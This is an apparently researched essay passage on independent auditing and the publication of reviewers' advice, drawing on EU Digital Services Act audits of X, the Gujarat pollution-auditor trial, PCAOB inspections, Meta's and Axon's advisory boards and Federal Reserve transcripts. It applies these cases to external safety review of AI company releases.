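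The Act partly protects auditors' independence. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same subjects in the previous year, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses its auditor, and can replace it after one year without explaining why.

The first platforms joined the list in April 2023 and published their audits in November 2024. At that pace, the first audit of OpenAI and the company's reply would appear in about March 2028. Until then, the best evidence on how the law works comes from social networks and online shops.

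### How X answered its first auditor

FTI Consulting (2024) audited X, formerly Twitter, between March and August 2024. It was an unusual choice, since EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was also the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. The Commission had been investigating X over the same duties since December 2023. FTI wanted X to assess the risks of each system that selects posts for users. It also questioned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought leaving the posts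 up might itself create risks.

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) has 37 entries. In most of them X described a change it had made or planned, such as recording its board's discussions of risk in the minutes. In 12 entries it rejected the recommendations outright. It sometimes gave more than one reason, but the main ones were these:

| X's main reason for rejecting the advice | Entries | Example of the advice |
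|---|---|---|
| The Commission is investigating the same duty | 5 | Measure whether safeguards reduce risk |
| The auditor had already given a positive finding | 3 | Consider a button for labelling commercial posts |
| The Commission has yet to issue guidelines | 2 | Verify users' ages |
| X's existing practice already complies | 2 | Apply the rules consistently to accounts with many followers |

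Some of these replies are informative. FTI wanted X to email advertisers, as well as notify them in its advertising tool, whenever it restricted their ability to earn money from ads. X answered that "advertisers must access the tool frequently to manage and monitor their ads", so an email would add little. Any advertiser can judge whether that is true. X also defended its separate process for complaints about high-profile accounts, saying that several experienced analysts review each complaint under the same policies that apply to all other accounts.

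The replies about the investigation are much worse. X used almost the same paragraph in four of the five entries. It cited "significant regulatory uncertainty", warned that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and wrote that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations". It didn't discuss whether any of the recommendations was a good idea. Waiting can make sense when a regulator might soon require something different, but under almost any reading of the law, X would have needed to know whether its safeguards worked. Albert reasonably calls the investigation a weak excuse.

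X also offered little instead. It entered "Not applicable" under alternative measures in 11 of the 12 entries. In the remaining entry, on age verification, it said it was willing to adapt its measures later. The Act requires platforms to describe any alternative they have taken, but doesn't require them to take one, so a platform can reject advice, do nothing else and still fill in the form correctly.

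Almost two years after rejecting one of FTI's recommendations, X agreed to something close to it. X has to keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, and FTI recommended letting people search the archive across several countries at once. X refused because of the investigation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to use. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the plan that followed, in which X promised better search features, among other changes. The fine is a much more likely reason for X's promise than the published rejection.

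FTI had rated the archive "positive with comments", so even the strictest auditor of the first round was milder than the Commission. X had warned that FTI and the Commission might disagree, and they did, but the Commission wanted more from X than FTI had.

An external auditor will check the promised changes, and this time X must fully implement any recommendations instead of explaining why it won't. A board of national regulators still considered the audit arrangements insufficient. In response, the European Commission clarified several points that X must consider and said it would monitor the issues the board had raised.

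### What happened when X changed auditors

For its next audit, X hired BDO, another large accounting firm. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to give no opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating a duty. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows this advice, giving no opinion on ten duties, including those on systemic risk. BDO reasoned that the Commission might have evidence BDO hadn't seen. Because of these gaps, BDO formally gave X an overall "Negative" opinion, but said it would otherwise have been "Positive with comments".

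BDO made no recommendations, so X (2025) wrote in each of the ten entries in its reply that no measures had been recommended. X was still fully obliged to explain any rejections, but it had no recommendations to reject.

BDO also gave favourable opinions on several duties that the Commission was not investigating and on which FTI had criticised X:

| Duty | FTI in 2024 | X's reply | BDO in 2025 |
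|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules objectively | Positive with comments; wanted consistent treatment of all accounts | Rejected | Positive |
| Protect children | Negative; wanted strong age verification | Rejected | Positive |
| Assess systemic risks | Negative; wanted a full assessment of the systems that select posts | Rejected | No opinion |
| Keep a usable archive of advertisements | Positive with comments; wanted better searches | Rejected | No opinion |

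X may have improved between the two audits, but it had told FTI that it would not make the changes in the first two rows. A more likely explanation is that the auditors applied different standards. The Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", and BDO took this to mean following X's policies. A platform that faithfully applied a biased policy would pass that test. On children, BDO checked that X removes users under 13 and restricts the advertising shown to users under 18. Its published tests don't cover whether users give their real age, which was FTI's main complaint.

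In its 2025 reply, X gave no reason for changing auditors, and nobody has shown that it was looking for a more lenient one. It might have wanted a lower price or a firm with more staff. The Act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and some European rules on financial audits make companies change theirs periodically, because an auditor who stays too long may become too friendly. Still, Albert points out that of the 19 platforms and search engines with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress switched. X had received the harshest opinions on systemic risk, and anyone who knew BDO's industry group could have predicted that BDO would withhold its opinion on that subject.

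Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, even though FTI had criticised it. In the 2026 round, Pornhub again refused to check users' ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). So a company doesn't always drop a reviewer who embarrasses it, but Pornhub didn't follow FTI's advice even after two years of public criticism.

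The 2026 round was still incomplete at the start of December. The Act requires publication, but journalists had to build something like a public register. Scott and Jahangir have put the available reports from every round into a searchable library because the originals are long, legalistic and hard to compare.

### Better compliance or softer auditing?

Across all platforms, the audits became more favourable in their second year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 platforms and search engines, shows that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement. As one of the auditors, KPMG has an interest in the audits looking effective, but its figures are the most complete available.

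Part of the fall could come from auditors giving no opinion on some duties. KPMG's positive, mixed and negative shares add up to 100% in both years, so its calculation apparently leaves out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors gave 100 opinions in the first year, 11 of them negative, and no platform changed anything afterwards. If the auditors withheld five of those negative opinions in the second year, the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% (six of 95) without any improvement in compliance.

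This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of positive opinions in the example would rise only to 76%. Auditors also withheld opinions in the first year, so the share would rise only if they withheld more in the second. But the gaps are large where the risks are greatest. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties for about one platform in six.

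Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped in its first audit of Facebook, and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. He argues that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows this, and that an open investigation makes an independent opinion more useful. Auditors who give an opinion risk legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them, but FTI gave its opinions despite the same risk.

There is also good evidence of real improvement. Platforms had a year to act on the auditors' first recommendations, and negative opinions about how they explain their recommendation systems disappeared. Auditors did not become more lenient about everything, since negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion in the first round but had the largest share of them in the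 second. The mix of platforms also changed, since four in the second round had never been audited before.

The percentages can't settle the matter because they only reflect what auditors concluded, and many auditors tested very little. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth, because the auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents and interviewing managers. These techniques can confirm that a company has a procedure, but not that its algorithm behaves as the company claims. Earlier researchers cited in the paper created TikTok accounts that never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked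 only that TikTok gives users an explanation would not have discovered that these explanations were false.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the platform shows them. Similarly, an AI evaluator can send dangerous requests to a filter instead of reading the company's description of it. But these techniques only help if the auditor wants to find problems.

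### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An example with invented figures shows why an honest audit firm might hold back a harsh finding. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years, so the relationship is worth $1 million. A harsh finding has a 40% chance of losing the client, which is an expected loss of $400,000. If the firm overlooks the problem, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes its failure and does $2 million of damage to its reputation, which is an expected loss of $200,000. The firm therefore expects to lose $200,000 less by overlooking the problem.

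Two changes would reverse this. If someone else assigned auditors to clients, a harsh finding would no longer put the $1 million at risk. If independent checks raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 25%, overlooking the problem would cost $500,000 on average, which is more than the harsh finding would cost.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested both changes together. Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as platforms do under the DSA.

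The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly placed about half of the factories under new rules for two years. These factories could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

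Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the readings these auditors reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate amount, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

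This is some of the best evidence on any remedy for biased reviewers, because the factories were randomly assigned to the two groups, which makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other way. We can't tell which change mattered most, since the experiment introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeated measurements together. The regulator receiving the audits could also fine factories or shut them down, which gave them a reason to respond to honest audits that AI companies currently lack.

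AI companies would also be harder to audit this way, because a second measurement can show whether an auditor lied about a chimney but not whether a release should have waited a month. A second evaluator could still check some of the evidence behind such a recommendation, for example by rerunning the monitoring test in the filter case.

Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of qualified reviewers, and only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models in depth. If a regulator drew at random from four of them, it would sometimes send one with little knowledge of the relevant danger. A less demanding version would let someone other than the company's executives choose the reviewer. Anthropic has partly done this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve reviewers. Choosing the reviewer independently would still be of limited use if executives could narrow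 the subject of the review, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Publishing criticism only if it goes unfixed

American law takes another approach to the firms that audit public companies by not letting them choose their inspectors or exclude awkward subjects from inspection. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. Its own staff inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

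The board immediately publishes the part of each report that describes audits the firm did badly, but it doesn't name the clients. It initially withholds its criticisms of quality control across the firm, such as how well partners supervise their staff. It publishes those only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

When only rejected recommendations are published, a firm can avoid public exposure completely by fixing the problem, which it can't do under ordinary publication. It has no reason to fear candid criticism that it intends to act on, and the inspector has less reason to soften that criticism. Inspection is compulsory, so the firm can't avoid being criticized in the first place.

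Publication does seem to hurt the firms criticized. In *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014), Albert Nagy found that audit firms lost a significant share of their market after criticisms of them became public. Clients may have left for other reasons, since a firm that can't fix its quality control in a year probably has other problems that clients notice. But the result fits the idea that the threat of publication gives firms a good reason to fix their problems.

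The rule is slow in practice. The board criticised Deloitte's quality control in a report of May 2008, but published the criticism only in October 2011, after deciding that Deloitte had not done enough to address it in the first 12 months. It was the first time the board had published such criticism of one of the four largest firms. Investors had relied on Deloitte's audits throughout the financial crisis without knowing about it.

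An AI company could release several models during a 12-month grace period. In the filter case, a much shorter grace period would suit the recommendation to retrain the filter, which the company can still follow after the release, but not the recommendation to delay the release. The public also never learns about problems that a company fixed in time, so it can't tell a company that needed constant correction from one that needed none.

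The accounting board, which employs inspectors and has legal powers, decides whether the firm has fixed the problem. A rule for AI companies would need a similar body, because a company couldn't be trusted to make that decision itself.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 as a permanent body of outside reviewers. The board hears appeals about individual posts, and Meta has promised to obey these rulings. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta can reject these recommendations but has to reply publicly within 60 days.

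Meta tried to make its Oversight Board hard to control. It put $130 million, which it cannot take back, into a trust that funds the board. Meta chose the first four co-chairs and helped them choose other early members, but the board now has the main role in selecting new ones. Meta can't remove members for rulings it dislikes. The board also picks most of its cases from users' appeals, so Meta can't keep a subject from the board simply by not referring it.

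By the end of 2024, the Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations to Meta, and it counted roughly three-quarters as carried out, in progress or, by Meta's account, work that Meta was already doing. That figure has the same weaknesses as any acceptance rate, but the board, like the National Transportation Safety Board, grades the replies itself. It has one category for recommendations that Meta says it has implemented but has published no proof of, and another for those Meta has "omitted, declined or reframed", so Meta can't hide a rejection by answering a slightly different question.

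The reasons Meta gives for rejecting advice are often specific enough to dispute. In 2022 the board reviewed cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta removed them. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them in full or in part. Meta rejected a recommendation to publicly mark which of these accounts received the protection, saying the label could attract people who wanted to abuse the system. A security expert could assess that risk, and a reader can see that Meta also had a less flattering reason to keep the list private.

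The history of cross-check also shows that the board's members, though independent and free to publish whatever advice they liked, couldn't advise on something Meta hadn't told them about. When Meta asked the board in 2021 to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump, it did not mention the programme. It later told the board that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then reported, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, that the programme covered millions of users. The board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

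Meta can also make its largest decisions without consulting the board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April, three months after the new rules took effect, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without any public sign that it had first studied their effect on human rights. An AI company with an equally independent board could publish an answer to every recommendation and still keep the board from reviewing its most important release.

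### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, civil liberties advocates and former police officials. The board could only advise, but it published reports, and Axon sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to for the time being.

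In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would use Taser-armed drones in situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. It also set out the safeguards it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

On 24 May that year a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for use in schools, along with a network of cameras to help operators find an attacker. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had just rejected. The board had very little notice and urged Axon not to make the announcement.

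Smith paused the project on 5 June after public criticism from the board and others. The next day, nine of the 12 members announced their resignation. They objected to both the drones and the surveillance the plan would involve, and wrote that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner.

The public learned about the eight-to-four vote within weeks because the members were free to talk about it. A nondisclosure agreement like the one METR signed for its gpt-oss review could have prevented that, or at least given the company a chance to object first. Axon's pause came much faster than any change X made after its first audit. But the Uvalde shooting had already drawn enormous attention to the subject, and ethics board members who resigned over an obscure technical recommendation would probably get much less.

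Resigning also meant the critics could no longer see Axon's plans early or vote on its next product, and it left the company free to replace them. Later in 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council and chose its members.

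## Do reviewers say less when their advice may be published?

Axon's advisers made their eight-to-four vote public, and nine of them resigned. An employee who depends on her salary may not want to oppose her employer so openly. If the evaluator in the filter case knows that the public may read her advice, she could leave out her recommendation for a month's delay or word it more mildly. She could also tell the executive in person and write nothing down. Or she could rerun the test before she writes, so that nobody can fault her numbers.

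The candour effect is any change in what reviewers will say or write because the public may see it. It can be good or bad, though opponents of publication tend to call all such changes "chilling". If a reviewer stays silent, the company loses her advice, whereas softer wording only hides how strongly she feels. If she speaks instead of writing, the executive still hears her, but a board or regulator has nothing to read. If she works more carefully, her advice improves.

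### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best-studied case is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The news surprised most members, though a few had already known about the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones, five years after each meeting. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected publication.

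Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied this change using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, and the other members would then give their views. Meade and Stasavage read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with him. In a summary of the work, they report that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy. They found no effect on the formal votes, which the Fed had always published. If members had simply come to share Greenspan's views, they would also have voted with him more often.

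The raw counts are less reassuring. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, took them from the same dataset, leaving out 1993 itself:

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Views recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against the decision | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |

Spoken disagreement fell by about six percentage points, and dissenting votes fell by almost seven. Publishing the transcripts gave members no new reason to change their votes, so something else was probably making the committee more agreeable. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the votes also covered which way the committee was leaning on future rates. Meade and Stasavage may have been right to adjust for economic conditions, but their conclusion depends heavily on those adjustments.

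Readers may also come across a much higher rate of disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported that 28% of voting members' stated views on the interest rate differed from Greenspan's, but later corrected this to 11.8%. The counts in the table give 11.6% for the two periods combined, so the mistake was probably in the published figure, not the underlying data.

Gardner and Woolley (2017) raised further doubts in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. They noted that members rarely disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, that new appointments had added moderates, and that Greenspan may have been seeking more agreement. They also searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases people use when giving reasons. These terms appeared in 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% after it. But most of the increase dated from Greenspan's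 appointment in 1987, and publication had no significant effect after they controlled for the chairman and other factors.

This is good evidence that members kept giving reasons, but not that they kept objecting, because five reasons for agreeing with the chairman score as well as five reasons for disagreeing with him.

### More conformity and more preparation

Prat's earlier model shows how an expert who wants to look able may ignore her own information. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested for this kind of harm and for a possible benefit, that experts prepare better when others will judge them.

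They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, from 1989 to 1997, so new appointments can't explain their main results. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented a reading of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, members reacted to Greenspan's proposal, which gave them more room to improvise and to follow his lead.

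After 1993 the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out prepared remarks more and talked to each other less. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

Many other things changed in those years, so Hansen and his co-authors also compared newer members with colleagues who had spent longer in the Federal Reserve system. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from publicity because outsiders don't yet know how good they are. Suppose that after 1993 newcomers asked four fewer questions per meeting and veterans asked one fewer. Changes that affected everyone, such as a calmer economy, would account for the drop of one question in both groups, and the newcomers' further drop of three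 would suggest concern for reputation.

In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers brought more data and covered a wider range of subjects. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about half of the earlier average. In the policy discussion she also used more numbers, but relative to the veteran, her questions fell by about half of the earlier average and her statements by a third. She also kept closer to the subjects her colleagues were discussing.

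To measure conformity directly, the researchers used software to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics. They used Meade's record of spoken disagreement to find which topics tended to accompany dissent, then used each member's topics to estimate how likely he or she was to dissent. On average this likelihood did not change after 1993, but newcomers became slightly less likely to dissent than veterans, by about 3.5%. When the researchers used the original record of dissent instead of their estimates, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The evidence that publicity made newcomers ask fewer questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them dissent less.

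Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the benefit of better preparation against the loss from conformity. They measured whether other members later talked about the topics a member had raised, and gave more weight to later speakers who were themselves influential. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the benefit was larger than the loss.

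That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the findings behind it. A newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would want to talk about next would also look influential, and a topic can come up again without leading to a better decision.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied the quality of decisions more directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell after 1993, more than twice as much among the governors in Washington as among the presidents of the regional banks. They used a statistical model of how members form and state their views to estimate how often each would recommend the right policy. By this estimate, members who expected their advice to be published disagreed less but were right more often overall, mainly because they hid their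 personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

The result depends on the model's assumptions about which policy was right. Publicity improved recommendations in recessions but made them worse in booms, when the right policy in the model is to tighten. Asking for higher rates while business is good loosely resembles asking an AI company to delay a promising release, since both mean giving up visible gains now to prevent a harm that may never come. The average result may therefore not apply to requests for delay.

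By contrast, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports a laboratory experiment in which Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes compared committees under three levels of transparency. Members pooled what they knew less well when outsiders could watch them. But the experimenters gave participants their information, so nobody could respond to publicity by learning more. A design like this can detect conformity but not better preparation, which was the main benefit at the Fed.

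### When the discussion moves elsewhere

Greenspan warned Congress in 1993 that publication would turn the transcripts into a "sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would settle matters one to one before the meeting. Swank and colleagues argue that this is largely what happened. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited board members before meetings to explain where he was leaning. Greenspan later replaced these visits with a board meeting the day before, which Meyer described as "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting.

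The regional presidents did not attend those talks, so comparing them with the governors gives a rough test. Among voting members, the governors' spoken disagreements fell 71% between the two periods, from 17 to 5, while the presidents' fell 29%, from 31 to 22. We would expect a larger fall among the governors if they had moved their arguments out of the recorded meeting. But nobody kept records of the private talks before 1993, so they may have been just as common then. Private talks also can't explain the changes among newcomers, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out.

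An AI company would find it even easier to move a discussion off the record. Under Anthropic's policy, the board receives the internal feedback on each risk report. If an employee worries that her comment will become public and raises it in conversation instead, the executives may still act on it, but the board and the Trust won't know she made it.

The Bank of England tried to allow for this. In 2014 it asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review how it published its rate-setting discussions. Warsh sought to protect genuine deliberation while opening up more of the process. He suggested that members first explore the issues without a published transcript, then explain their decisions in a later session. The Bank would publish a transcript of that session after a long delay, so that the members' reasons would still become public. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey praised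 his report for taking the drawbacks of transparency seriously.

### Journal referees

Scientific journals ask outside experts, called referees or reviewers, to assess each paper and recommend whether to publish it, but the editor decides. Referees are therefore in roughly the same position as the evaluator. Journals have separately tested the effects of revealing referees' names and of publishing their reports.

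In the late 1990s, the medical journal BMJ ran a randomised trial in which it asked some referees to reveal their names to the paper's author and kept others anonymous. The two groups wrote reviews of much the same quality, but 35% of the referees asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. The journal then made signed reviews its normal practice.

In 2010 Susan van Rooyen, Tony Delamothe and Stephen Evans reported a second trial at the BMJ. All the referees signed their reviews for the author to see, but the researchers told half of them that the signed review might also appear on the journal's website. According to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the trial randomised 558 manuscripts and analysed 471. Editors' and authors' ratings of review quality showed no important difference between the groups. Referees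 who were told their reviews might be published spent an average of 25 minutes longer on them.

The trial is much weaker evidence about whether possible publication keeps reviewers silent than about whether it lowers the quality of their reviews. Of the 1,039 referees the researchers approached, 55% declined to take part. Some were surely just busy, but others may have disliked the idea of publication, and the trial could only compare reviews by people who had accepted that risk. If the most nervous referees declined, we can learn little about them from the finding that quality did not suffer.

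Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied a gentler policy in which five Elsevier journals began publishing referees' reports but let each referee decide whether to be named. They compared 18,525 reviews of 9,220 submissions from before and during the pilot, and found no significant harm to referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or the time they took. Only 8.1% of referees chose to reveal their names. The study had no random assignment, so other changes at the journals could have hidden an effect, but it is much larger than the BMJ trials.

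| Study | What changed | Effect on willingness | Effect on the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1990s | The author learned the referee's name | More refusals | No important change in quality |
| BMJ, 2010 | The public might read the signed review | 55% declined to join the trial | No important change in quality; 25 minutes longer |
| Five Elsevier journals, 2019 | The public could read the report, with the name optional | No significant change | No significant change in recommendations |

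These studies suggest that referees object more to being named than to having their reports published. The 8.1% signing rate doesn't prove that the others were afraid to sign, because many people leave an optional box empty. But some of them would probably have declined to review if signing had been mandatory.

Reviewers may also soften their wording, though the evidence is mixed. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of many studies, describes a randomised trial in which signed reviews tended to be more courteous. Another study found that referees used no more hedging words where journals required names than where names were optional. In a small survey of software engineers, most said they were more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews when they weren't anonymous. Courtesy does no harm if the reviewer still states the criticism clearly, as in "The filter misses most long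 conversations, and I would not release the model yet."

Referees also differ from safety staff because a rejection mainly affects the paper's author, while a safety recommendation could cost the staff member's own employer $10 million.

### Weaknesses that companies left out

Listed American companies must disclose serious flaws in their own financial controls, and the evidence on how candidly they do so is less encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also created the board that inspects audit firms, requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year and report any "material weakness", meaning a flaw that could reasonably let a serious error into the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

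Sarah Rice and David Weber, in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), studied companies that had to correct their published accounts and that attributed the errors to poor controls. These control weaknesses must have existed when the companies published the original accounts, but only about a third of the companies had reported them at the time, and the share fell over the years. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large or needed to raise money, and more likely if they had new managers or new auditors.

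Some managers probably didn't know about the weakness, since it's much easier to find one after someone has found an error. But ignorance doesn't easily explain why companies seeking money from investors reported fewer weaknesses. And new managers have an obvious reason to be candid, because they can blame their predecessors.

In a later study with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber asked whether companies suffered for staying silent. After companies corrected their accounts, lawsuits and management changes were more common at those that had reported their weaknesses beforehand than at those that had not. A likely reason is that managers who had admitted a problem could no longer say they were unaware of it. In the earlier model of how a rejection harms a company, the largest part of the harm came from dated proof that the company had known of the danger. The companies that reported their weaknesses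 seem to have suffered this harm, while silence let others avoid it.

The rule also gives managers a reason to argue about labels. They must publish a material weakness, but can report a lesser flaw, called a significant deficiency, to just the auditor and the board's audit committee. An auditor who wants to keep the client may accept the lesser label. With gpt-oss, OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting a recommendation only if the reviewers had labelled it high urgency. If every AI company had to do the same, a manager could avoid publicity without silencing the evaluator, by persuading her that the month's delay was of medium urgency.

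### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has formal procedures for staff who disagree with its safety decisions. An employee who won't sign off on a document can file a "non-concurrence" explaining why, and managers must answer it in writing. For a more serious dispute, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues, one chosen from names the employee suggests, then studies the matter and reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision that the employee can appeal.

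Once the case is closed, the employee can ask the commission to publish the file, which contains the dissent, the panel's analysis and the manager's decision. The commission removes sensitive details before publication. Few other organizations routinely give safety employees a way to get their rejected recommendations published.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector stationed at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and he wanted the plant shut until its owner showed that it could withstand such shaking. The commission's managers rejected his argument and then his appeal. The Associated Press reported the dissent in August 2014, while it was still confidential. The commission published the file the following month, so seismologists could read both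 Peck's argument and the commission's reasons for rejecting it.

The procedure hasn't removed employees' fear of using it. In 2018 the commission's staff completed a study of reprisal and chilling effects, using surveys and interviews. Some employees who had raised differing views believed they had been punished for it, for example in their performance ratings, and others said they kept quiet because they expected to be. These beliefs can't establish how often managers really punished anyone, but an employee who expects to lose a promotion keeps quiet even if that expectation is wrong.

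Publication can't be the main cause of this fear, because the employee has a say in whether the file becomes public. Her managers know who she is either way, and they rate her performance. The same is true of the evaluator in the filter case. Keeping her advice unpublished would protect her from an unfair headline, but not from the executive whose launch she tried to delay.

Staff can reduce this risk by acting together, because a manager can sideline one dissenter more easily than a group. In 2016 seven of the commission's electrical engineers filed a public petition, as private citizens, about a power supply flaw that affected nearly every American nuclear plant.

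### The advice, the name and the reply

These cases suggest that reviewers would be more candid if a company published their safety advice without naming them than if it named them. OpenAI did something like this in its gpt-oss model card, where it listed the recommendations without saying which of the three reviewers had made each one.

However, removing a reviewer's name may hide little from colleagues. If only two people test the biological weapons filter, everyone who works on the release will know who found the problem. Anonymity would still protect the reviewer from strangers and future employers. A company could hide her identity better by publishing advice from a team, or by waiting until several releases had passed, although a long wait would make the advice less useful to the public.

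None of the studies isolates the effect of publishing the reply. Committee members already knew that the public would learn their decision, and referees knew that the author would learn whether the journal had accepted the paper. In principle, a reply could encourage reviewers, because they would know that someone had to take their point seriously, but it could also deter them if executives used it to belittle reviewers. The nuclear regulator's files show that a reply can reject an argument at length without attacking the person who made it, but those files come from an agency whose staff have civil service protection.

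### Employees with shares and evaluators who need access

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so publishing a safety employee's advice could cost both her and her colleagues money. Her colleagues' resentment may deter her from speaking up much more than her own loss would. Suppose she and 2,000 colleagues each own shares worth $1 million, and publication lowers the share price by 0.5%. She loses $5,000, which probably won't stop someone who believes that the filter could help a terrorist. But her colleagues lose $10 million between them, and they know whose advice it was.

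Companies can also use shares to pressure people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Six of the seven who gave their names had already left the company they were writing about. This is a tiny group, and people who write such letters aren't typical, but their choices fit the evidence from journals that being named is the main obstacle.

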